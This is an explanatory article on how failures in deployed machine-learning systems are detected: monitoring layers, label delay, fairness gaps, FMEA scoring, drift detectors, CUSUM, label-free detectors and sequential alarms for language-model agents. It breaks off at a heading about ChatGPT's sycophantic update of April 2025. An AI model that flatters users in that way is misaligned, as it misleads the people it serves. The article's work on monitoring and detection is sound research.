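# Detecting failures in AI systems: metrics, alarms, human observers and harms that are hard to see

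## How a failure in an AI system comes to be noticed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data now help decide who gets a loan, which patients a doctor sees first and how a chatbot responds to its user. Such a system can produce wrong or harmful outputs even though its servers respond and its logs contain no errors. Engineers call this a silent failure. They look for these failures by monitoring, which means collecting data from a system in use and checking whether it still does what it should. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources on the practice. Engineers monitor older kinds of software mostly for speed, availability and error rates. According to the review, all of these can look normal while a model's predictions get worse or one group of people begins to fare worse than another.

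### A loan model that runs and fails

A hypothetical lender scores loan applications by computer. Its software gathers an applicant's income, debts and payment history and feeds them to a model, a mathematical function that analysts fitted to the records of past borrowers. The model estimates the applicant's probability of default, and the lender refuses anyone whose estimate is above a cut-off. The analysts had to define "default" before they could predict it. Conventional credit scores, according to *Credit Scores* (2024), predict whether a borrower will be 90 or more days late with a payment on any debt during the next eight quarters.

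In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rule, and the code can often catch a breach of it. The loan model's rule is instead a pattern in old records, and the program has no right answer to check its output against. Suppose the company that supplies income figures switches from income before tax to income after tax. Every value is still a positive number of a believable size, so the format check passes. But applicants all look poorer than they are, and the lender starts refusing people it would have accepted a week earlier. Or suppose unemployment rises, and incomes that used to cover a loan no longer do. Engineers use the word "drift" both for changes in the inputs and for changes in how inputs relate to outcomes.

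A model can also be bad from its first day, without any drift. The records used to train it may have included few people from some group, or the analysts may have trained it on a proxy label, a measurable stand-in for the quantity that matters. In all these cases the model still takes in numbers and produces a probability without crashing.

### What the lender can watch, and how soon it would know

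Naveed and colleagues sort monitoring by component: data preparation, the model, any multi-step agent built on it, the servers, and the application that uses the output. Sorting by type of evidence is more helpful for understanding when a failure becomes visible. The types range from service health through input data, outputs and outcomes to effects on people. Evidence further along this list is generally more relevant but arrives later.

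Service health metrics cover response times, error rates and whether the servers are up. They show a fault within seconds or minutes. They would reveal a crashed scoring service, but not a problem with the income figures.

Input data is available as soon as applications arrive. Comparing this week's incomes with last year's would probably expose the switch to after-tax figures within days, but it would also flag harmless changes, such as an advertising campaign that brought in younger applicants. Outputs are equally quick to check. A drop in the approval rate from 62% to 51% in a week shows that something has changed, but not whether the model is wrong or the applicants are riskier.

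Only outcomes can settle that, and an outcome used to check an output is called a ground-truth label. The wait for it is the label delay. For a default defined over eight quarters, the full wait is two years, although missed payments start to appear earlier. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 papers, found that engineers use drift as a stand-in for performance because labels are so often missing at the moment of decision. In the 2026 review, changes in input data are among the properties that engineers monitor most, but engineers monitor changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the kind of drift that makes a model wrong, in only two of the 94 sources.

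A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) counted 390,644 applications in the 2012 records of LendingClub, an American online lender. The company rejected 337,277 of them, so repayment is unknown for 86%. More data of the same kind does not help, as a small example from Mansouri, applied here to loans, shows. Suppose the lender knows the outcome for a quarter of applicants, half of whom defaulted, and compares a model that always predicts repayment with one that always predicts default. The two models are equally accurate on the known cases. If everyone in the other three quarters would have repaid, the first model is wrong for 12.5% of all applicants and the second for 87.5%. If all of them would have defaulted, the error rates are reversed, but the lender's records are the same in both cases.

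One partial remedy is to guess the missing outcomes. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a separate, simple model to label only rejected applicants with very high or very low scores, because rejected applicants come from a different part of the population than accepted ones. Mansouri instead asks analysts to declare how far the odds of default may differ between applicants whose outcomes are known and applicants with the same data whose outcomes are not. If half of the first group defaulted and the odds may differ by a factor of two, the default rate in the second group lies between a third and two thirds, and the analysts get a range for the model's worst errors instead of a single figure. Recovering a few hidden outcomes can then narrow that range. In tests where Mansouri hid known repayment outcomes, recovering about 16% of them removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty when they were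 chosen for their effect on the estimate, and 16% when they were chosen at random.

Effects on people come last and are the hardest to collect, because they happen outside the lender's records. A loan can pay for training that leads to a better job, or it can become a debt that ruins someone. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, modelled a lender whose decisions change the credit scores of people who later apply again. They found that the lender's accuracy can improve after deployment because applicants have become less creditworthy. If the lender wrongly refuses someone whose finances then decline, refusing that person again counts as a correct prediction.

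Few organisations monitor the whole range. None of the 94 sources in the 2026 review covers all five of its component layers, only eight cover four, and most concentrate on the model.

### Metrics, alarms and people

People learn of a failure in an AI system through a metric, an alarm or a person who notices something odd. A metric is a number that the system's operators compute regularly from its inputs, outputs or results, such as the weekly loan approval rate. An alarm is a rule that alerts someone when a metric crosses a threshold. The person who notices something odd may be an engineer, a loan officer, an applicant or a journalist.

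Metrics, alarms and human observers all depend on a definition of failure, a baseline, data and someone who acts, but in different ways. A metric needs a baseline and someone to read it. An approval rate of 51%, for example, means nothing until someone knows that it used to be 62%. An alarm replaces the reader with a threshold, which somebody has to choose before the failure happens. If the threshold is too tight, there are so many false alarms that staff stop looking, which is called alert fatigue. People can notice a failure that nobody defined in advance, but they must see the decision, have some idea of what a proper decision would have looked like, and be able to reach somebody with the authority to change the system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) similarly requires any claim that a system is reliable to come with a definition of failure, the conditions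 of use the claim applies to, and evidence.

The best figures on how often people report failures come from *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, against 13.7% elsewhere. Alarms were false 11.0% of the time in generative AI services, against 3.8% elsewhere. Monitors can also miss bad answers, which helps explain why people reported so many incidents. One alarm fires when more than 4% of a service's calls fail within an hour, but a badly written or harmful answer does not count as a failed call. In 14.5% of the severe incidents that the researchers read closely, either the service returned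 bad content without an error or a safety filter misfired. Users often reported these incidents.

Part of the difference arises because the AI services were newer. Nearly half were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other software. The figures cover only detected incidents, so they can't show what share of all failures people catch. Staff took longer to resolve incidents reported by people than those raised by monitors, and passed more of them on to another team (14.3%, compared with about 9%).

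Noticing a failure is only one part of monitoring, which Naveed and colleagues divide into six stages: define what to monitor, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Software now does most of the detecting and notifying. People still do most of the defining and analysing, the stages where the sources report the most trouble. The two most common complaints are the difficulty of locating the cause among connected components (31 sources) and unclear responsibilities or missing skills (30). There is little evidence of how well the monitoring tools work. Of 78 sources that present a monitoring method or product, 45 offer no formal evaluation and nine report an evaluation in live use.

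### Four measures from one table

Suppose that, as an experiment, the lender grants every loan for one month, whatever the model returns, and records which applicants the model flagged as likely to default. Two years later it knows which of the 1,500 borrowers defaulted. The borrowers belong to two groups, A and B. The figures are made up.

| | Group A | Group B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
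| Defaulted | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Defaulted, with a flag | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Repaid | 900 | 400 | 1,300 |
| Repaid, with a flag | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of good borrowers with a flag | 8.9% | 20% | 12.3% |

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a system flags, here 160 of 200 defaults. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 160 of 320. Accuracy is a poor substitute for either, because a model that flagged nobody would be right about 1,300 of the 1,500 borrowers, the same number as this model.

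Both measures depend on where the lender sets the cut-off, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the system scores a random real case above a random other case, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 200 × 1,300 = 260,000 pairs of one defaulter and one good borrower, and an AUROC of 0.85 would mean that the defaulter has the higher risk score in 221,000 of them. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, some faults do not affect it. If an error added ten percentage points to everybody's risk score (and no score hit the ceiling), refusals would go up but AUROC would stay the same.

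A fairness gap is the difference between two groups on the same performance metric. In the table, the gap is zero for sensitivity and positive predictive value, but 11 percentage points for the share of good borrowers who were flagged. The lender would normally have refused these flagged borrowers. Group B defaults twice as often as group A, and when default rates differ, an imperfect model that catches some defaulters cannot equalise all three measures at once.

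### Four dates

Four moments in a failure are worth dating. Onset is when the failure began. First signal is when evidence of it first existed, whether or not anyone looked. Recognition is when those responsible accepted that there was a failure, and correction is when they fixed it. The time from onset to recognition is the detection delay.

In the earlier example of the lender's income figures, the supplier switches to after-tax income on 1 March. By 8 March the approval rate in the lender's logs is lower than in any week of the past year. Brokers complain through April, staff blame the economy, and on 20 May the head of lending accepts that the data is wrong. A repair goes live on 2 June. The detection delay is 80 days. The technical part, waiting for evidence to exist, took seven days, and for the other 73 the evidence was there but nobody had acted on it. A better alarm might have shortened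 those 73 days, or staff might have explained it away too. Raising that question requires distinguishing the first signal, on 8 March, from recognition, on 20 May.

The dates are less clear in practice. Slow drift may have no clear start. The date of correction is also ambiguous, because the repair on 2 June does nothing for people the lender refused in April. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Commission's draft template for incident reports has fields for a start date, an end date and a date of detection but doesn't define them. One company could therefore enter the day of the repair as the end date, and another the day the harm stopped.

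### Scoring how hard a failure is to detect

Engineers in safety-critical industries try to judge how detectable a failure would be before it happens. Their method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), lists the ways each step of a process can fail and scores each failure from 1 to 10 for occurrence, severity and lack of detectability. For occurrence, a 1 means the failure happens in under 0.01% of cases and a 10 means over 5%. Severity ranges from no effect to catastrophic. For lack of detectability, a 1 means the failure has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of going unnoticed and a 10 means more than a 1 in 5 chance. Engineers multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

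*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) applies a version of this scoring method from radiation therapy to a hospital where a model marks organs or tumours on scans and physicians then read the result. A hardware failure scores 1 × 5 × 1 = 5, because it is rare and everyone notices it. Input of a kind the model was not built for scores 2 × 5 × 3 = 30, since the output would usually look wrong. A model that is not robust, meaning that small variations in the image can cause errors, scores 3 × 8 × 10 = 240. Its typical error is a missed tumour, which makes the scan look clean. The journal version, *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, keeps the same scores.

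Most of that eightfold difference comes from detectability. If the plausible error were as easy to spot as the input error, its number would be 72. The team chose the score of 10 as a deliberately cautious assumption, without knowing anything about a particular model, but they supported it with a demonstration. A model that outlined livers well on test images drew a clearly worse outline after they altered one image in a way people can hardly see.

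A wrong treatment requires both a faulty output and a physician who fails to recognise the fault, so a strong check by physicians would justify a lower D for the model. If the lender sends its refusals automatically, it has no such check, and a plausible but wrong score still has a D of 10.

Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that FMEA scores are subjective and can vary a lot between teams, and that it is doubtful whether multiplying them makes sense. A more basic limit is that FMEA only ranks failures that somebody has listed. Pan and colleagues list twelve failures of AI systems, from overconfidence to unsafe actions by software agents, and pair each with signals that might expose it. For example, they pair drift with rising errors on a fixed set of known cases. The list does not include unequal treatment of groups of people.

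### Why bias and opacity are hard to see

Bias rarely shows in a single case. The refusal of one good borrower from group B looks like any other refusal, and the bias is visible only when rates are compared across many borrowers. Among 50 good borrowers from each group in the table, the model would flag about four in group A and ten in group B, and chance alone would produce a difference of that size roughly one time in ten. With 400 from each group, the counts would be about 36 and 80, and chance would no longer be a serious explanation. But this calculation assumes a lender that grants every loan and waits to see who repays. In normal business, the lender never learns which refused applicants would have repaid. It can see that it refuses 16% of group A and 32% of group B, but it can attribute the gap to group B being riskier, which is true in this example. To measure the unfair part of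 the gap, it would need the missing repayment outcomes.

The applicant is even less able to notice a failure, because she knows her own income and that she was refused, but cannot see the file of a similar person whom the lender accepted. She may not even know that a model was involved. Opacity means that affected people or overseers cannot find out that a system was used, or why it decided as it did. This matters for detection because, as Sidhu and colleagues argue, companies may be unable to detect some incidents with diffuse effects by themselves. Detection then depends entirely on reports from the people affected, who often have the least information to compare.

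An organisation that wants to check its own system for fairness needs to know which group each person belongs to. In the United States, according to *Credit Scores*, the law bars credit scoring models from using race, colour, gender, religion or marital status, in order to prevent discrimination. But a lender that responds by never recording those attributes has no direct way to compute a fairness gap. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues finds that fairness gets comparatively little attention in practice. Missing data does not fully explain this, since tools for such checks exist, and the review counts 17 sources that offer some support for monitoring fairness, safety or similar concerns.

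People can also disagree about what counts as a failure. In the table, a lender that checks sensitivity finds no gap, while one that checks good borrowers finds a large one. Valdrighi and colleagues describe a further disagreement, over how to respond to a gap. An egalitarian would try to make the burden on the two groups equal, while the view they take from the philosopher John Rawls is that the burden on the worse-off group should be as small as possible. Suppose the lender starts refusing 32% of group A as well. The gap in refusals falls from 16 points to zero and an egalitarian alarm would stop, although nobody in group B is better off and 160 more people in group A have no loan. An alarm on the refusal rate of the worse-off group would keep firing. The lender has to choose between these two aims before it can judge whether it has fixed the failure.

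## Drift alarms in a simulated month of monitoring

In a simulation, the experimenter decides when the data changes, and so knows when drift began and which alarms were false. Nobody knows either for certain in a live system. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, ran five common drift detectors once a day through simulated 30-day months and counted the alarms.

The data came from Adult Income, a public census dataset with about 30,000 records after cleaning and 14 features (input columns such as age or occupation). Each day Singh drew a random batch of 50 to 500 records and compared it with a fixed reference set. In the first experiment, the batches came from the reference data, so every alarm was false. In the second, Singh gradually raised the ages in the batches by 5, 10, 15 or 20 years over ten days. Singh ran each set-up five times with different random numbers. Neither experiment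 included a model whose predictions could get worse, so the results cover changes in the inputs, not harm.

### Five ways to compare two batches

Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI). An analyst cuts a feature into bins, such as income bands, and compares the share of records in each bin now (p) with the share in the reference data (q):

PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q), summed over the bins

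The PSI is zero when the shares are identical. Suppose that before its supplier switched to after-tax income, the lender had 25% of applicants in the lowest band, 50% in the middle and 25% at the top, and that it now has 50%, 40% and 10%. The three terms are 0.173, 0.022 and 0.137, so the PSI is 0.33. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) discusses a common rule of thumb that treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change and 0.25 or more as a substantial one. Singh and *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, both put the upper threshold at 0.2. Neither upper threshold is based on a calculation of how often chance alone would push the PSI above it.

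In a two-sample test, the analyst assumes that both batches come from the same distribution and calculates the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed. The alarm fires if this probability, the p-value, is below a chosen level, usually 5%. At the 5% level, each test has about a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test applies this to one feature at a time and measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If 25% of the reference records but 40% of today's batch are people under 30, the gap at age 30 is 15 percentage points. With a large reference set, chance alone produces a maximum gap of more than about 10 points in 5% of batches of 200 records, and of more than about 19 points in 5% of batches of 50. With the alarm set at these thresholds, a maximum gap of 15 points would set it off for a batch of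 200 but not for a batch of 50.

The other three detectors examine all features together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar records are within each batch with how similar they are between the two batches. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) directly estimates the difference between the two distributions. For both methods, the software reshuffles records between the batches, 100 times in this simulation, to see what differences would arise by chance. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell today's records from the reference records. Singh set its alarm to fire at an AUROC of 0.6, slightly better than guessing.

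### A month in which nothing changed

The table shows on how many of the 30 days each detector fired although the data had not changed, averaged over the five runs.

| Detector | 50 records a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
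| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |

With 50 records, the PSI alarm fired every day of every run. The PSI formula doesn't adjust for sample size, so noise in small samples raises the result. With ten bins and a large reference set, noise alone produces an average PSI of about 9 divided by the number of records, which is 0.18 for 50 records and 0.045 for 200. With 50 records and a threshold of 0.2, one feature would cause a false alarm on about a third of days, and 14 independent features would cause one on nearly every day.

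For daily batches of 100 records, the same approximation predicts false alarms on only about one day in five, far fewer than Singh counted. Sparse bins probably account for much of the difference. A bin that normally holds 2% of records is empty in about 13% of batches of 100. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, software commonly replaces the zero with a tiny share, and that one bin can then add 0.1 to the PSI. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) also warns that a single sparse bin can dominate the PSI and trigger false alarms.

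The boundary at about 200 records is therefore specific to Singh's bins, features and threshold. Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that chance alone tends to produce higher PSI values when the sample is smaller or there are more bins. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* turns the index into a statistical test that accounts for sampling error.

With large samples, statistical tests have the opposite problem and can raise an alarm over a change too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half of the 100,000 customers in a bank's original data are men, and in a later sample of the same size 50.5% are. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the alarm fires, although few people at the bank would call the customer base unstable. The PSI for the same change is 0.0001. This matters in practice because a large bank can easily score more than 10,000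 new applicants a month. The team suggests also looking at direct measures of the size of a change, such as the overlap between the two distributions, which is 99.5% in this example and 75% in the lender's income-band example.

The differences between the four other detectors in the table are mostly too small to interpret. An average of 0.2 days means one alarm in 150 simulated days, and 0.4 means two. Singh describes persistent fluctuations in the KS, MMD and LSDD results, but for most batch sizes these amount to only one or two alarms.

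### Fifty features, thirty days

A lender has good reason to test each feature separately. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that two features can drift in opposite directions and leave the average predicted default rate unchanged, so an analyst who watches only that average would miss both. But each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm.

If the lender tests 50 independent features every day at the 5% level, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. That leaves a 92% chance of at least one false alarm each day, which would soon cause alert fatigue.

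The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature is then tested at 5% / 50 = 0.1%, and the chance of a false alarm on any one day falls to just under 5%. But the lender repeats the tests every day, which makes 1,500 tests in a 30-day month, and the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰, or about 78%. To keep that chance to 5% for the whole month, the lender would have to set the level of each test at about 0.003%. Real features are usually correlated (for example, people with higher incomes ask for larger loans), so the true chance of a false alarm is often lower and the correction stricter than necessary.

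Tests at stricter levels also miss more real drift. If an ordinary test of an average catches a shift 80% of the time at the 5% level, it catches the same shift about 31% of the time at 0.1% and about 9% at 0.003%. The lender can regain the lost sensitivity only by collecting more records per test or waiting for the shift to grow.

Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, with some loss of sensitivity. The detailed results do not support either claim. For KS, LSDD and MMD, the false-alarm counts are identical with and without the correction at every batch size, and Singh gives no detection rates for the corrected versions. Singh also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007 for 14 features, but 0.05 / 14 is about 0.0036. MMD and LSDD each run one test on all features together, so there is no obvious reason to divide their significance level by the number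 of features.

The uncorrected KS counts look suspicious too. If the 14 features were independent and any one of them could set off the alarm at the 5% level, the alarm should have fired on about 15 of the 30 days, but Singh counted 0.2. The software may have applied a correction in both settings. The trade-off follows from the arithmetic, but this experiment does not show how large it is.

### From the start of the drift to the first alarm

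The second experiment used 200 records a day. Singh measured each detector's sensitivity, defined here as the share of the ten drift days on which it raised an alarm. The average number of days from the start of the drift to the first alarm is in brackets.

| Detector | Ages up 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30% (7.4) | 68% (4.2) | 86% (2.2) | 90% (2.0) |
| PSI | 40% (5.2) | 66% (3.6) | 74% (3.2) | 84% (2.6) |
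| LSDD | 8% (7.0) | 48% (5.8) | 64% (4.4) | 74% (3.6) |
| Adversarial validation | 0% | 0% | 28% (8.2) | 46% (6.4) |
| MMD | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

MMD had no false alarms at this batch size in the first experiment, and here it never fired. Singh attributes this to default settings that respond poorly to a change in a single feature. PSI did best on the smallest shift, but it also fired falsely on about 5% of ordinary days, so some of its detections were probably due to chance. KS had the best balance of the five.

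Detection time depends heavily on how the drift arrives. When ages rose in equal daily steps, the KS alarm first fired once they had risen by roughly three to four years, whatever the final shift. A 20-year drift reached that point on the second day, while a 5-year drift took about a week.

The simulation has an exact onset and a first alarm, but it doesn't include people who have to believe the alarm or make repairs. Singh's times therefore leave out the wait for recognition, which took 73 of the 80 days in the earlier lender example.

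### Adding up the evidence

All five detectors judge each day's batch separately, so weak evidence from Monday is not added to weak evidence from Tuesday. Walter Shewhart's early schemes for factory quality control had the same weakness. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) says that rules that use only the latest observation can be very slow to detect small changes. The statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence over time in a cumulative sum, or CUSUM.

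Suppose the lender receives ground-truth labels and wants to know when its model's error rate has risen from 5% to 7%. The rule works as follows:

1. Start a score at zero.
2. For each labelled case, compute the logarithm of how likely the result is at a 7% error rate divided by how likely it is at 5%. A wrong prediction gives ln(0.07 / 0.05) = 0.3365, and a correct one gives ln(0.93 / 0.95) = −0.02128.
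3. Add this number to the score. If the score is now below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Fire the alarm when the score exceeds a threshold b.

About 16 correct predictions cancel one wrong one. At a 5% error rate there are 19 correct predictions for every wrong one, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 7% there are about 13, so the score climbs. Without the reset in step 3, a long period with few errors would push the score far below zero and hide a later failure.

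Halme and Koivunen give a simple way to choose the threshold. If b is the natural logarithm of some number of cases, the average interval between false alarms is at least that number. For one false alarm per 10,000 cases, b is ln(10,000) = 9.21. The expected delay then depends on how fast the score climbs after the change. Its average gain per case is the information (formally, the Kullback–Leibler divergence) that one case carries about the change:

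least expected delay ≈ ln(cases between false alarms) / information per case

For a rise from 5% to 7%, the information is 0.07 × 0.3365 − 0.93 × 0.02128, or about 0.00377 per case, and the delay is about 2,450 cases. For a rise to 10%, the information is about 0.0207 per case, and the delay is about 450 cases. The formula gives a lower limit on any detector's delay, and it becomes exact as false alarms become rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Gary Lorden's work, recounts his 1971 proof that CUSUM reaches this limit for the worst-case delay.

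Making false alarms rarer adds fairly little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average interval between them. Allowing one false alarm per 100,000 cases instead of one per 10,000 adds about 610 cases, or 25%, to the delay in detecting a two-point rise. The size of the deterioration matters far more, since a five-point rise takes less than a fifth as long to detect as a two-point rise. Better software can't remove this delay, because the data don't yet contain the evidence needed to detect the rise.

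At 200 labelled cases a day, 2,450 cases take about 12 days to collect. But a lender that waits two years for each label would hear the alarm two years and 12 days after the model got worse. If it tracked errors separately for a group that supplies a tenth of its cases, the 12 days would become four months.

CUSUM also requires the lender to know the error rate before the change and to guess the rate after it. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) calls the assumption of two known distributions "extremely oversimplified". A wrong guess delays the alarm. If the lender tunes the rule for 7% and the error rate jumps to 10%, the delay is roughly 640 cases instead of 450. If the rate rises only to 6%, the score barely trends upward and the alarm may take very long.

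Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) does not need the guess. It keeps a window of recent results and splits it into an older and a newer part at different points. If the average error in the two parts differs by more than chance would plausibly explain, it signals drift and drops the older part. The window therefore grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after a change. The threshold for this difference comes from the Hoeffding bound, as *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) explains. The bound holds for any distribution of errors, but as a result ADWIN generally needs more cases than a CUSUM rule with the right guess.

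CUSUM in this form and ADWIN both require a record of which predictions were wrong. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026), a survey of such methods, contrasts detectors that track a model's errors with detectors that compare inputs. Those that compare inputs need no labels but are more prone to false alarms.

### When the labels are missing

Suppose the lender's income figures fall by a fifth. If a recession has cut people's pay, the model is right to give higher risk scores, but if the supplier has switched to after-tax figures, the scores are wrong. When the figures are the same in both cases, the lender can't tell from them alone which has happened.

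*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves the closely related result that ordinary data that has drifted can produce exactly the same unlabelled stream as unchanged data with abnormal records mixed in. Any method that tells them apart without labels must therefore rely on some further assumption. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that if only the relation between inputs and outcomes drifts, the change does not appear in the inputs and can be detected only with labels.

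Harmless shifts often set off alarms in tests. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) compared detectors on 14 datasets and counted a shift as harmful if it lowered the model's accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. Seven shifts were harmful by this standard and seven were not. One of the harmless shifts, in the Adult Income census data that Singh used, raised the model's accuracy by 9.4 points, yet 12 of 15 existing detectors fired in practically every test. Several detectors, including MMD, caught most of the harmful shifts but also fired nearly every time on most of the harmless ones.

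#### Disagreement between models

One way to look for harm specifically is to compare different models that fit the same training data about equally well. These models mostly give the same answers on familiar inputs but diverge on inputs where the training data no longer determines the answer. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) built a detector called D3M on this idea in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*.

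During training, the engineers give the model a last layer that represents a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. Sampling from this layer produces many slightly different sets of predictions for the same inputs. To calibrate the alarm, the engineers use batches of familiar data that they kept out of training. For each batch, they find the sampled set that differs most from the main model's predictions and record the share of cases on which the two disagree. The shares from many batches show the normal range for this maximum disagreement. Once the model is in use, the software computes the same number for each new, unlabelled batch and raises the alarm if it is higher than, say, 90% of the calibration values.

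The team tested D3M on three datasets in which accuracy is known to fall. Given batches of 50 cases, D3M detected the drop 69% of the time for heart-disease records from other hospitals, 74% for a newly collected set of everyday images and 99% for tissue slides from other hospitals. With ten cases, the figures were 38%, 40% and 89%. The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points at 50 cases. Detectron, an older disagreement method, reached 82%, 83% and 96% at 50 cases, but it needs the original training data and further training during use. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that purpose.

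The researchers also tested D3M in a more realistic setting, using hospital records and a model that predicts death within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later six-month periods. Its performance hardly dropped, and D3M rarely fired. When they trained the model only on patients aged 18 to 52 and then ran it on data that included other age groups, its performance fell clearly, and both D3M and the competing detectors fired.

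The mathematical guarantee behind D3M assumes that the rule connecting inputs to outcomes stays the same, that the inputs have moved only a limited distance, and that plausible models disagree sufficiently more about the new data than about familiar data. A recession that makes the same income riskier breaks the first assumption. Even if the rule stays the same, the alarm fires hardly more often than its false-alarm rate when plausible models disagree about familiar data as much as about the new data, however many cases it processes. A more accurate main model makes this less likely, because it leaves less room for disagreement on familiar data.

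Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues developed a related detector, CALD, for models that read a whole training table as part of their input. CALD briefly retrains the model's final part to contradict its earlier predictions on the new batch while staying correct on a small labelled set of familiar cases. These two aims conflict less when the batch has shifted than when it resembles familiar data, so the model stays more accurate on the labelled set. CALD raises an alarm when that accuracy is unusually high.

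CALD fired in at least 99% of tests on six of the seven harmful shifts and in 71% on the seventh. It stayed silent in at least 92% of tests on four of the seven harmless shifts, but fired almost every time on two, in bank marketing and hospital readmission data. These figures are somewhat inflated because they take the better of two models for each dataset, and because the team chose one setting using data it knew had shifted.

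The researchers also explain why no detector of this type can be perfect. The detector responds to any shift in the inputs, but accuracy falls only if the shift brings more cases of the kinds the model gets wrong, and without labels nobody knows which kinds those are.

#### Alarms that hold for the whole month

D3M and CALD test one batch at a time, so repeated use brings back the problem of multiple testing. An alarm with a 10% false-alarm rate per batch, run daily, has a 96% chance of firing falsely at least once in 30 days if the batches are independent. Sequential tests instead limit the chance that a false alarm ever occurs, however long the monitoring lasts. CUSUM's threshold sets only the average interval between false alarms, so it will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough.

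*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a test works. From labelled data, the engineers calculate an upper limit for the model's original error rate. As new labels arrive, the software calculates a lower limit for the average error rate so far. The alarm fires when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than a tolerance, such as five percentage points. The lower limit includes a margin wide enough for it to hold at all times at once, so the engineers can check the alarm every day without further correction. The guarantee requires independent data and an error measure with a fixed range, but no assumption about the kind of drift.

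Without labels, Schirmer and colleagues estimate the lower limit from the model's own uncertainty. Suppose the model was uncertain but correct in 6% of all cases at launch, and is later uncertain in 25%. If it is still uncertain but correct in at most 6%, it must be wrong in at least 19%. The actual assumption is slightly weaker, because cases where the model is confident but wrong can offset some uncertain but correct cases above the 6%. But if a harmless change makes the model uncertain about more cases that it still gets right, the 19% is too high and the alarm may be false.

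The team tested the alarm on image classifiers that adjust themselves to incoming data, and allowed a 20% chance that it would ever fire falsely. The alarm fired fewer than 25 steps after strong noise appeared in the images. It did not fire on unchanged images, or on satellite pictures where errors increased but remained within the tolerance. The version with labels fired somewhat earlier.

The assumption held in most of these tests. The one lasting violation occurred on the strongest shift, with a model that did not adjust itself, and the hypothetical lender's model does not adjust itself either. An earlier method, from *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), also has a proven limit on false alarms that depends on an assumption, which failed when Schirmer and colleagues tracked classification errors under increasing noise. Engineers need labels to check whether either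 assumption holds for their own system.

A modest number of labels collected in advance can replace some of this guesswork. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies a sequential test to software agents that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. A second model scores each step. From past runs with known results, the researchers estimate how many times more likely a given sequence of scores is in a failed run than in a successful one. The alarm fires when this ratio passes a threshold. They set the threshold using the highest ratio that each successful past run reached at any step, so that checking after every step does not add false alarms.

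It takes at least 59 successful runs to be 95% confident that the alarm stops no more than 5% of successful runs. On one of six datasets, stopping failing runs early kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The guarantee covers new tasks only if they resemble those in the labelled set. If users start asking for something different, the false-alarm rate can drift too.

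## ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025

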